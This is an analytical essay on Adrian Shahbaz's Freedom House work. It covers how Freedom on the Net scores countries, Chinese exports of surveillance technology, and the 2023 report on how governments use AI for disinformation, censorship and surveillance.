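# Adrian Shahbaz on digital authoritarianism and the repressive power of AI

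## Adrian Shahbaz and how Freedom on the Net scores countries

Adrian Shahbaz is a researcher on technology and human rights. He spent more than a decade at Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit that promotes democracy and rates countries on how free they are. His best-known work is for Freedom on the Net, Freedom House's annual study of internet freedom. He was the sole author of "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism" (2018), an essay about governments that use digital technology to control their citizens. He wrote the main essay of Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with his colleagues Allie Funk and Kian Vesteinsson.

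When the 2023 essay appeared, much of the public argument about AI was about whether future systems might threaten human survival. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson did not dismiss that worry, but they wanted attention on how governments were already using AI to censor, watch and mislead people. Their evidence came from a survey of 70 countries, and its strength depends on how Freedom House scores them.

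### Career

Shahbaz holds a master's degree from the London School of Economics. Before joining Freedom House in 2013, he held research posts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the European Parliament and the United Nations' political affairs department. openDemocracy's author page, *Adrian Shahbaz*, lists him as research manager for Freedom on the Net. By the time of the 2018 essay, he was research director for technology and democracy, according to Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018). He also founded Election Watch for the Digital Age, which Aspen Institute Romania's *Adrian Shahbaz* describes as tracking the risk of censorship, disinformation and violence before national elections.

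In April 2022 Freedom House (2022) made him vice president for research and analysis. The National Press Foundation lists among his responsibilities Freedom in the World, Freedom House's flagship rating of political rights and civil liberties, and its work on media freedom and China's global influence. He kept writing about AI, and a 2025 Freedom House newsletter points readers to his analysis of AI surveillance in immigration enforcement. But his part in Freedom on the Net shrank. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) mention him only for feedback on the summary, and the essay for the following edition, Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), does not carry his name.

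Shahbaz seems to have left Freedom House in 2026, though it is not clear when, or what he does now. *Freedom in the World 2026*, published in March, still listed him as vice president (Freedom House, 2026). Freedom House's *Board & Leadership* page did not include him in May, and by November Yana Gorokhovskaia was director of research and analysis. The organization's *Our Experts* page still listed him in June, but with an office address that had already been replaced elsewhere.

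### How a country gets its score

Freedom on the Net scores each country from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most free. The score comes from 21 questions, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide the people who answer them. Five questions, worth 25 points in total, cover obstacles to access: the speed and cost of connections, government shutdowns, and who controls service providers and regulators. Another eight, worth 35 points, cover limits on content, such as blocked websites, forced deletions and covert manipulation of online debate. The last eight, worth 40 points, cover violations of user rights, which include arrests, surveillance, physical attacks and hacking.

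Each question is worth between three and six points, and freer conditions earn more points. Countries with a total of 70 or above are rated Free, those with 40 to 69 Partly Free, and those with 39 or below Not Free.

The *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes how Freedom House produced these totals until 2024. Staff recruited at least one researcher or organization for each country and trained them in the method. The researchers wrote a country report and proposed a score for each question, based on events in the twelve months from June to May. They then attended a regional meeting, where participants criticized and adjusted one another's draft scores under common coding guidelines. Finally, staff edited the reports and reviewed every score again so that a four would mean roughly the same thing in every country. More than 85 analysts and advisers took part in the 2023 edition.

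Freedom House accepts that governments may limit some rights, so not every restriction lowers a country's score. It judges restrictions by principles from international human rights law, under which they should be necessary, proportionate and open to appeal. It also rates the conditions people actually live under, so the conduct of companies and other nonstate actors can affect a score.

In the 2023 results, the United States scored 76 points, six above the threshold for Free. India scored 50, well inside the Partly Free band, and China scored 9, the lowest of the 70 countries. These scores rank the countries, but they don't show that Americans were eight times as free online as Chinese users. The total counts a point for affordable connections the same as a point for safety from assault. Nine of the 100 points depend on infrastructure and cost, so a rich state can score higher than a poorer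 one with identical censorship.

The three labels are even cruder. In the same year, Hungary was labeled Partly Free with a score of 69, while Serbia, with 71, was labeled Free along with Iceland, which scored 94.

A more serious limitation for the debate on AI is that no country receives a separate AI score. Researchers weigh ten subquestions under the question on state surveillance, which is worth six points, and one is whether state bodies use AI to monitor people online without proper oversight. They also consider, under the question on blocking, whether the state buys technology to automate censorship. The current checklist includes generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, among the services that a government may force to restrict material. All these assessments are combined in the total, so readers can't tell from a four-point drop alone whether AI had anything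 to do with it.

### Scores and counts

Many of the study's headline findings are counts of countries rather than scores. In 2023, for example, Freedom House reported that people in 55 of the 70 countries had faced legal repercussions for expressing themselves online, and that generative AI had been used in at least 16 countries to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate.

Researchers add a country to such a tally once they find the practice there during the coverage period. One prosecution is enough, and further prosecutions don't change the count. Similarly, one fabricated recording is enough, however many voters it reached and whether or not anyone believed it. A rising count is therefore reasonable evidence that a practice has spread to more countries, provided that researchers have not simply become better at spotting it, but not that the practice has become more frequent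 or more effective.

Some tallies require more than an isolated case. One counts countries where authorities carry out widespread arrests and impose prison terms of several years for online activity. The number of such countries rose from 18 in 2014 to 31 in 2023.

Freedom House also converts counts into shares of the world's internet users, which are easy to misread. It estimated in 2023 that 78 percent of users lived in countries where people were arrested or imprisoned for posts on political, social or religious issues. That figure includes every user in those countries, the great majority of whom were not arrested. China and India have so many users that reclassifying either country would change the figure sharply.

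Neither kind of number therefore shows how much harm AI has done. A score reflects how severe conditions are but doesn't separate AI from other factors, and a count can isolate AI but doesn't measure severity. Judging the harm requires looking at the individual cases behind the count.

### A changing set of countries

Comparisons over time are also difficult because Freedom House has changed the list of countries. It covered 65 in 2018 and 70 in 2023, after dropping Syria and adding Costa Rica, Ghana, Iraq, Nicaragua, Serbia and Taiwan. As a group, the added countries were freer than average. The average score in 2023 was about 52.2, but it would have been about 51.1 without them. A reader who compared the raw averages of the two editions would mistake about a point of difference, caused by the choice of countries, for an improvement in freedom.

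Freedom House inverted the Freedom on the Net scale in 2019 to match Freedom in the World. In the 2018 edition, a high number meant a less free internet, so an 80 from that year corresponds to a 20 today.

The largest change came in 2026, when Freedom House "paused" coverage of 34 countries and kept 38. Vesteinsson says the 38 were chosen to cover a range of regions, regime types and internet controls. That is a sensible way to preserve variety, but the sample is not random, so the results may not apply to the countries left out. The table compares the 2026 edition with two earlier ones, using 2025 figures from Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025).

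| Edition | Countries | Declined | Improved | Share that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 | 29 | 20 | 41% |
| 2025 | 72 | 27 | 17 | 38% |
| 2026 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 42% |

The number of declining countries fell from 27 to 16 in a year, but their share rose. Even the shares are only roughly comparable, because they describe different groups of countries.

Changes in coverage distort population figures more. In 2023, 17 percent of the world's internet users lived in countries rated Free. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report 9.1 percent for 2026. Much of this fall is probably due to reduced coverage, because users in a Free country drop out of the "free" share when Freedom House stops assessing that country, even if nothing there has changed. The 2023 edition covered 88 percent of users, while Vesteinsson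 put the 2026 coverage at about 71 percent in a launch presentation that Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. It is safer to compare the same country across editions. The United States, for instance, scored 76 in 2023 and 73 in 2026.

The 2026 essay includes a request for donations but doesn't explain the pause, which was almost certainly due to a lack of money. The US State Department had funded the project through a multiyear grant, which the government terminated on March 4, 2025, during its freeze on foreign assistance. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) reports that Freedom House laid off a large part of its staff. Hendrix and Jahangir link the reduced research in the 2026 edition to the same cuts.

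The cuts altered the scoring as well as the sample. For the 2025 edition, Freedom House had its own staff research and score all 72 countries, and consulted outside experts on the scores for most of them. It also replaced the full country reports with summaries. A small change in a country's score between 2024 and 2025, such as the three-point fall for the US, could therefore partly reflect the change in who did the scoring. Vesteinsson attributes the US decline to restrictions on civic space, and he describes surveillance of activists and prosecutions of online journalists that continued into the following year, so there is a good case that the decline was real.

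### Objections to the index

The most basic objection is that the scores are expert judgments. Two careful people could read the same shutdown order and differ by a point, and Freedom House publishes no margin of error with its totals. It has responded with a public checklist, coding guidelines, regional meetings and a final review. These steps protect against one eccentric researcher, but less well against assumptions that all the researchers share, and in 2025 Freedom House gave up the regional meetings, where researchers had to defend their scores to one another. Outsiders also cannot always tell who did the work. In 2018 the analysts for 23 of the 65 countries asked to remain anonymous because some governments punish this kind of research.

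Critics have also long accused Freedom House of favoring countries that are friendly to the United States. Its history gives some grounds for suspicion, since it was founded in 1941 to promote American involvement in the Second World War. In 2016, the political scientist Nils Steiner tested the accusation on Freedom in the World, the organization's democracy ratings, by checking whether countries with close ties to Washington scored better there than in other indices. He found strong evidence of such a bias in the ratings from before 1988 and weaker evidence for later years. His finding is a reason to suspect a similar bias in Freedom on the Net, but it does not establish one, because Freedom on the Net uses a different questionnaire and did not exist before 1988.

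The 2023 scores at least rule out a crude version of the charge. Turkey, a NATO member, received 30 points, and Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner, received 25, the same as Belarus. Eight countries scored higher than the United States. But these scores alone would not reveal a bias of three or four points toward allies. Finding one would require the kind of comparison with outside measures that Steiner made.

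The objection about funding has changed since Shahbaz wrote his essays. The State Department and Google helped pay for both the 2018 and 2023 editions, and the other donors in 2023 included Amazon and Verizon. These companies have an interest in the results, because one of the 21 questions concerns technology companies' collection of user data and the reports end with demands on the industry. Proton, which sells a virtual private network (a tool for getting around censorship), helped fund the 2025 edition, and governments that block such tools lose points.

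Freedom House replies that its donors have no influence over the content of its publications, and that private US donations pay for all its research on the United States. An outsider cannot verify the first claim, but the 2023 report is some evidence for it. Freedom House called on Congress to reform or repeal American surveillance laws, even though the State Department helped fund the project. It also blamed overreliance on corporate self-regulation for leaving people's rights exposed, while Google and Amazon were among its donors. Subtler effects, such as influence on which topics get an essay, would be much harder to detect.

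The complaint about State Department money has not applied to new editions since March 2025, but the one about companies has, if anything, become stronger. Google and the Dutch foreign ministry were among the funders in 2026. That February, Freedom House (2026) announced Jamie Fly as its new chief executive and said it was moving toward a "private- and public-sector funding model". Fly came from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, including their police and military agencies.

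## The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism (2018) and the surveillance reports of 2019 and 2020

In its 2018 edition, published in October, Freedom House reported that internet freedom had fallen for the eighth year in a row. Scores dropped in 26 of the 65 countries and rose in 19. In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Shahbaz (2018) blamed disinformation, the unchecked collection of personal data, and a growing number of governments copying China's methods of censorship and surveillance. He argued that together these trends threatened democracy as well as the internet.

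Shahbaz argues that a democracy needs a public forum where citizens can argue and settle disputes, and a private life that neither the state nor companies can watch at will. Disinformation damages that forum, while data collection erodes privacy and helps people who want to manipulate voters. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in spring 2018, the public learned that a political consulting firm might have obtained Facebook data on as many as 87 million people.

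Authoritarian governments then used both problems as excuses. *Freedom on the Net 2018*, the Freedom House booklet that contains the essay, lists 17 governments that approved or proposed restrictions on online media in the name of fighting "fake news" and manipulation. Thirteen countries prosecuted citizens for spreading false information. Egypt passed a law requiring anyone with more than 5,000 social media followers to get a license. States including China and Russia demanded that companies store citizens' data inside the country, where security agencies could reach it.

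Sometimes the excuse was based on a real problem. In March 2018, extremists in Sri Lanka used Facebook to call for the killing of Muslims, and the government blocked four platforms. Shahbaz still thought such shutdowns were disproportionate, because they also stop people from dispelling rumors or checking on their families.

### What "digital authoritarianism" means

Shahbaz helped to popularize the term "digital authoritarianism" but didn't coin it. Fredrik Erixon and Hosuk Lee-Makiyama of the think tank ECIPE had already used it as the title of a paper, *Digital Authoritarianism* (2011). They wanted governments to challenge Chinese censorship at the World Trade Organization as a form of trade discrimination. In April 2018, a US congressional commission on China held a hearing called *Digital Authoritarianism & The Global Threat to Free Speech*.

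Shahbaz did not formally define digital authoritarianism. He used the term for governments' control of their citizens through technology, and his model was China's "extensive censorship and automated surveillance systems." In *Digital authoritarianism*, Roberts and Oosterom reviewed the academic literature and found that much of it uses this and similar terms without defining them clearly.

The main unsettled question is whether a government must intend to repress people for its actions to count as digital authoritarianism. Requiring intent would exclude a democracy that tracks everyone's movements to stop an epidemic, but dropping that requirement would include a lot of ordinary democratic policy. Shahbaz and his colleague Allie Funk seemed to favor the broader definition in 2020, when they criticized US restrictions on TikTok and an EU court ruling against a data-sharing agreement with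 the United States. Both measures were supposed to protect people from foreign surveillance, but Shahbaz and Funk thought they lent respectability to the separate "national internets" that China, Iran and Russia had long wanted.

### How China exports its methods

The part of the essay about China's influence abroad attracted the most attention. Shahbaz described three channels for that influence, and Freedom House counted the countries in each.

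Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars on new media or information management for people from 36 of the 65 countries. In November 2017, officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of foreign infrastructure projects, attended a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management." They visited a company whose products included tools for monitoring negative public opinion in real time. Other sessions were for journalists, including a group from the Philippines who visited for two weeks and senior media staff from seven Arab countries who took a three-week course. This training may have been more extensive than Shahbaz knew. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* cites new evidence that China trains far more foreign police than researchers had thought.

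Chinese companies had also installed internet or mobile equipment in at least 38 countries. Shahbaz worried that local and Chinese intelligence agencies could use these networks to monitor traffic. This is the weakest of the three counts as evidence of repression, since the buyers included Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan. But censors can use the equipment. The political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) note in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* that Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect traffic and can block it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries and linked them to censorship in at least 18.

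The most direct channel was AI surveillance. Companies such as Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk had supplied facial recognition or other intelligent monitoring systems to 18 countries. Only five were rated Not Free, while eleven were Partly Free and two, Armenia and Germany, were Free. Most of the customers were therefore in the middle category, where a new surveillance system could plausibly make a political difference. The count doesn't cover how the police used the systems.

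### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

Shahbaz's most striking example was the framework agreement Zimbabwe signed in March 2018 with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* describes plans for a national face database and for security systems at airports, railway and bus stations.

The deal was unusual because Zimbabwe, Shahbaz wrote, would send biometric data on millions of its people to China, where CloudWalk would use it to train its facial recognition software. Such software is trained on large collections of photographs and tends to make more mistakes with faces unlike those in the collection, and a Chinese company had few pictures of people with dark skin. The Zimbabweans whose data was sent would have no say. Shahbaz expected the better software to help China's own police and to appeal to other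 autocrats, so that each export would improve the product for the next customer.

It is less clear how much of this happened. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* reports that the Zimbabwean government eventually realized what the data was worth and demanded a better deal, and that Hikvision then made an offer. But in 2022, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* described CloudWalk as slowly getting closer to a database of every registered voter. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that the government had spent $20 million on the first part of a $100 million surveillance contract with Huawei, and that Hikvision software was going into a national facial recognition system.

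Shahbaz was therefore right that Zimbabwe wanted mass facial recognition and that Chinese firms would compete to provide it. The most novel part of his warning was that Zimbabwean faces would make CloudWalk's software more accurate, and none of these accounts shows that they did.

### The comparison with nuclear science

Shahbaz ended his discussion of China by comparing AI with nuclear science. He wrote that both would "inevitably fall into the hands of governments" that wanted them for authoritarian ends, and that democracies would be tempted too. He therefore wanted civil society, journalists and official oversight bodies to watch how agencies and companies used AI. He thought the official bodies could also help stop transfers to China of technology with both benign and harmful uses.

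The comparison with nuclear technology captures the fact that surveillance tools have two uses, since the same camera network can find a lost child or identify a protester. It is less useful for working out how to control them. Inspectors can count centrifuges and track uranium, but software is easy to copy and cameras are ordinary consumer goods. A nuclear weapon is also dangerous in almost anyone's hands, whereas the harm from a surveillance system depends heavily on whether courts and journalists can restrain the people who run it.

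### Does China cause the repression?

Much of the essay's case for Chinese influence depends on timing. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Uganda and Tanzania passed restrictive laws after Chinese companies and officials became more active in Africa.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Officials or journalists from more than half the countries in the survey had attended Chinese sessions, so plenty of bad laws would have followed a training even if the trainings had no effect. The Gambia was also on the list of participants, yet it rose from Not Free to Partly Free in the same edition, after its longtime dictator had left office. Vietnam is the strongest example, because its law resembled China's as well as following a training. But Vietnam is a one-party state with its own reasons to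 control the internet, and Shahbaz acknowledged that it wasn't always clear what went on in the seminars.

Scholars also object more broadly that governments adopt these systems because they want them. Zimbabwe fits this account. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* quotes a CloudWalk director as saying that the Zimbabweans had come to China with a comprehensive plan covering infrastructure, technology and biology. Venezuela is a more mixed case, because its officials wanted control themselves but learned from China's example how to get it. The government worked with the Chinese company ZTE on an identity card that records voting and party membership. Carter and Carter quote a Venezuelan adviser who said, "What we saw in China changed everything," and added that officials wanted "citizen control."

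Companies outside China also sell surveillance and censorship tools. *The New Technological Rival of Democracy*, a KHAR Center paper, cites Belarus, which used technology from Sandvine, a North American company, to block websites after its disputed 2020 election. In 2021, French authorities charged executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies over sales of surveillance tools to Libya and Egypt. Democracies are also heavy users of surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies.

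### What the trade data show

With two quantitative studies from 2025, we can test the argument on more than anecdotes. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems, which monitor urban areas, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

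Raw counts could mislead because China exports a lot in general, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. They also adjusted for the sizes of the exporting and importing economies and the distance between them. After these adjustments, and compared with its exports of other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The same calculation for the United States gave a figure indistinguishable from zero.

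Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and the economists found no such pattern in mature democracies or in other technologies. They infer from this that unrest leads governments to buy the systems. If they are right, the finding supports Shahbaz's fear about the technology's purpose, but it also supports his critics, because governments frightened by unrest are the ones seeking a supplier.

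The data are limited because they come largely from companies' announcements, include sales to private buyers, and don't show how a country used what it bought. The difference between regimes is largely in whom they buy from. Mature democracies in the sample imported an average of 18.2 systems each, more than twice as many as the other countries.

Carter and Carter studied the effects of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. The projects were worth about $1.6 billion, most of it for telecommunications. For each country, they estimated how digital repression would have developed without Huawei, based on countries that had no such projects. In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more surveillance, internet shutdowns and filtering, and to more targeted repression of people for what they posted. They found none of these effects in democracies.

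They attribute the difference to motives and institutions. In Uganda, Huawei engineers reportedly helped security officials intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader. Huawei has denied this. Only three countries received more Huawei technology than Costa Rica. But when Costa Rica's president set up a unit that collected confidential data on citizens, prosecutors raided his offices, and he disbanded the unit.

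Carter and Carter also found that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous, poorer countries and to those that already received Chinese aid. Once they controlled for such factors, autocracies were no more likely to get the projects than democracies. This can be reconciled with the finding about surveillance AI because the products are different. Most countries need a phone network, and Huawei's equipment can be 30 percent cheaper than its rivals', while a facial recognition system is more obviously useful to a government that fears its citizens.

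In both studies, Chinese technology reaches governments that are likely to abuse it, and the Huawei study has fairly good evidence that they do. Shahbaz claimed much of this in 2018, before anyone had tested it statistically. His larger claim, that Beijing was deliberately building a network of countries that would follow its lead, has much less support, because selling a cheap product to willing buyers would produce most of the same data.

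### Social Credit and the African Union

Shahbaz's account of China's Social Credit System has not held up well. He described a nationwide system, due for full rollout in 2020, that rated citizens' "trustworthiness" from their online and offline behavior, and he thought the abuses against Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang foreshadowed its effects.

No nationwide score for citizens ever appeared. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, researchers at the German institute MERICS, concluded in 2021 that the social credit system was a fragmented collection of blacklists and regulatory records, aimed mostly at companies. Some cities experimented with scoring residents. Police in Xinjiang relied on a separate surveillance system. Shahbaz correctly warned readers not to confuse the state's plans with Sesame Credit, a voluntary service run by an affiliate of Alibaba, and correctly reported that blacklists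 kept millions of people off planes and trains. Many of those people had failed to obey court judgments, often over debts, but critics of the government were also blacklisted.

He also repeated an allegation about the African Union. China had paid for the organization's headquarters in Addis Ababa and built its computer network, and security staff reportedly discovered in 2017 that the system had been sending confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. The French newspaper *Le Monde* published the story in January 2018, citing anonymous sources. China's ambassador to the African Union called it absurd, and the head of the organization's commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, said during a visit to Beijing that it was false. Shahbaz mentioned neither denial. The African Union had reasons not to offend a major donor, so the denials don't settle the matter, but the essay should have presented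 the claim as disputed.

### Monitoring social media (2019)

Shahbaz and Funk co-wrote the next year's essay, "The Crisis of Social Media." They found that at least 40 of the 65 governments had advanced programs for monitoring social media, and that 15 of these had started or expanded theirs in the previous year.

Police could always read public posts, but only a limited number of them. The newer tools collect posts in bulk and use machine learning to sort them by subject or mood, map who knows whom, and flag people for attention. Semptian, a Chinese company, advertised a system that it said was monitoring more than 200 million people in China. Expertise also came from the United States. Philippine officials had gone to North Carolina to learn from the US Army how to set up a monitoring unit, and American immigration agencies were using similar tools. This was a useful correction to the 2018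 essay, in which the United States appeared mostly as a counterweight to China.

Shahbaz and Funk estimated that the programs covered 89 percent of internet users in the survey, or nearly three billion people. Few of those people would ever have had an officer look at their posts, but automation has its own dangers. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them."

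### Surveillance during the pandemic (2020)

In "The Pandemic's Digital Shadow," Shahbaz and Funk argued that governments were using COVID-19 to justify surveillance that people might otherwise have resisted. Contact-tracing or quarantine apps had appeared in 54 of the 65 countries. In at least 30, governments were working with telecommunications providers and other companies on mass surveillance.

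These counts include apps that handled data very differently. Some had phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth and checked for contact with an infected person on the phone itself, so the authorities never received a list of anyone's contacts. Others, such as Bahrain's, sent people's locations to a central database. Moscow's quarantine app also required people to send selfies to prove they were at home.

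Many of the measures proved temporary. Norway's first app uploaded users' locations, and the government switched it off in June 2020 after objections from the data protection authority and Amnesty International. Singapore had promised to use its program's data only for contact tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes, and the government shut the program down in 2023. China closed its national travel-tracking app in December 2022. In June 2022, authorities in Zhengzhou had misused a similar system by turning the health codes of more than 1,300 people red, mostly to keep bank customers from protesting over frozen deposits.

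Physical infrastructure lasted longer than the apps. Moscow used its facial recognition cameras to catch people who broke quarantine in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police used the same cameras to detain people in the metro on their way to protests.

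## The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence (2023): findings on disinformation and censorship

Shahbaz had been writing about automated surveillance for five years when he, Funk and Vesteinsson published their essay on AI in October 2023. They argued that AI could make censorship, surveillance and disinformation "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective," and make censorship harder for the public to notice. They did not think AI had created a new kind of repression. In TIME's *Global Internet Freedom Declines, Aided by AI* (2023), Funk said AI was increasing the scale of digital repression but had not replaced its traditional forms.

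A chart in the Freedom House booklet lists six rights that AI can harm and mentions surveillance under four of them, but surveillance has no chapter of its own. The two chapters on harms are about disinformation and censorship, and Freedom House's summary of the report, *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), mentions only those two. The report covers surveillance least, although surveillance is the use of AI that leads most directly to arrests. This may be because Shahbaz and Funk had already covered AI surveillance in 2019 and 2020.

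### Hired commentators and fake news anchors

People still spread most disinformation in 2023. Freedom House found progovernment commentators, who push a government's line while hiding their connection to it, in at least 47 of the 70 countries, twice as many as a decade earlier. Governments often hired public relations firms or social media influencers, partly so they could deny involvement.

*The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that disinformation networks would adopt generative AI, and found that it had already been used to distort political or social debate in at least 16 countries. In Kyrgyzstan, one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated network of bots that created 150 fake profiles a day. Before Nigeria's election in February 2023, a manipulated audio clip made it sound as if an opposition candidate was planning to rig the vote.

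"The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" describes 16 as a probable undercount. Many AI companies did not require labels on what their tools produced, so fact-checkers had trouble telling whether a clip was synthetic. Even when they could tell, they often couldn't find out who had made it.

Those are good reasons, but the count also mixes repression with ordinary dirty politics. The American examples include videos from accounts tied to the Trump and DeSantis presidential campaigns, one of which showed Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. In Pakistan, Imran Khan, a former prime minister in conflict with the military, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police. So unless the undercount was large, fewer governments must have used generative AI against their own citizens than there are countries on the list.

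Venezuela is the clearest case of a state using AI to spread disinformation. In early 2023, its state media circulated videos from "House of News Español," which the essay describes as an English-language channel that did not exist. AI-generated anchors presented flattering coverage of the country's economy. The videos' creators used a tool from Synthesia, a company whose customers can type a script and have a realistic avatar read it.

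Freedom House first wrote that Synthesia had produced the broadcasts. On November 21, 2023, it corrected the online essay to say that clients had made them with the company's tool, which Synthesia called a violation of its terms of service. The booklet still has the original wording. Even the corrected essay introduces the case by saying that AI companies are "being enlisted" for disinformation campaigns, which suggests more cooperation than the facts support. But the corrected account is better evidence for the essay's argument about cost, because it shows that a propaganda office could buy a subscription and didn't need a partner in the AI industry.

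The essay presents no evidence that the Venezuelan videos changed anyone's mind. It also describes a similar campaign for the Chinese Communist Party, with anchors from a fictitious "Wolf News," and reports that those videos were of poor quality and reached few people.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people deny something real. Once the public knows that convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend."

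The essay's main example comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In April 2023, leaked recordings seemed to capture Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, disparaging colleagues in his own party. He said the clips were AI-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic.

His denial doesn't seem to have helped him much. The following month he lost the finance ministry and moved to a less powerful post in charge of information technology. Experiments suggest that such denials work only some of the time. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. They found that calling a scandal "misinformation" helped politicians recover support when people had read about it, but did not reliably help when they had seen video. That may change as people get used to fake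 video.

A case from Ethiopia shows how hard such disputes can be to settle. State-affiliated media released audio that supposedly tied a militia to the killing of a ruling-party politician. An organization then reported that the audio had been manipulated with AI. A fact-checking group later accused that organization of being fake.

### What happened in the 2024 elections

*The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the dangers of AI-assisted disinformation "will skyrocket" as people learned to get around chatbots' safeguards, and expressed particular concern about the elections due in 2024.

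Shahbaz did not write any of the next three editions. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) largely withdrew the alarm about elections in the first of these, *The Struggle for Trust Online*. They still found plenty of AI-generated propaganda, such as messages and images from a network of accounts supporting Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. But they concluded from the available evidence that disinformation campaigns using generative AI had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes."

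Other counts found similar results. The European Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking network that the EU set up, found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by *Wired* and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

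Like the count of 16 countries, these figures leave out fakes that nobody recognized. Funk and colleagues acknowledge a "major research gap" in detecting such campaigns. Even so, fact-checkers would have had to miss a huge number of fakes for AI to rival ordinary lies, miscaptioned photos and edited clips. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's evidence review *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay add that exaggerated warnings can themselves lower people's trust in democracy.

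AI also helped some of the people governments were trying to silence. While Khan was in prison during Pakistan's 2024 election, his party used an AI avatar to deliver speeches he had written there. The Belarusian opposition created an AI-generated candidate that, unlike a real one, could speak freely without risking arrest.

### Can AI change people's minds?

The events of 2024 don't show that AI can't persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the position by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

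The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. AI beat them by another 4.6 points. Its advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

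These experiments are compatible with the quiet elections of 2024. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether they would have felt the same on election day. The essay's examples were also fake videos, recordings and posts, which people scroll past, whereas the large effects came from conversations in which someone spent several minutes reading arguments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads, but their participants were also in a survey experiment. The researcher David Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that outside an experiment, people first have to engage with the bot.

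The 2023 warning about a flood of fake content looks overstated for the elections it was about. Governments may have more to gain from a chatbot that people already consult, especially if they can control its answers. The essay covers that possibility in its discussion of censorship.

### How a law leads to automated removal

"The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" describes how a government can make platforms find and remove posts themselves, instead of ordering each removal. A law bans broad categories of speech, such as anything that harms "public order" or "morality," gives companies a short deadline for removing banned material, and threatens to fine or block them if they miss it. A large platform has too many posts for human moderators to check in time, so it uses software to check them.

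The software makes mistakes, particularly with slang and languages other than English. A company risks a fine for leaving up a banned post but usually pays nothing for deleting a lawful one, so it has reason to set the filter to remove doubtful cases.

When Facebook or YouTube removes a post, the user sees the platform's decision and may never learn that a government was behind it. "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" suggests that this could ease what scholars call the "digital dictator's dilemma," in which a ruler must weigh the benefits of censorship against the anger it causes.

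Freedom House counted at least 22 countries with rules that required automated moderation, either explicitly or by setting deadlines too tight to meet without it. (The website's key findings give 21, while the essay and the booklet give 22.) Vietnam is a strong example because it gave platforms one day to remove "toxic" content after being notified, and officials later demanded that companies use AI. Nigeria is a weaker example because its code of practice allowed 48 hours, and Freedom House couldn't tell whether anyone had enforced it since the change of government in 2023.

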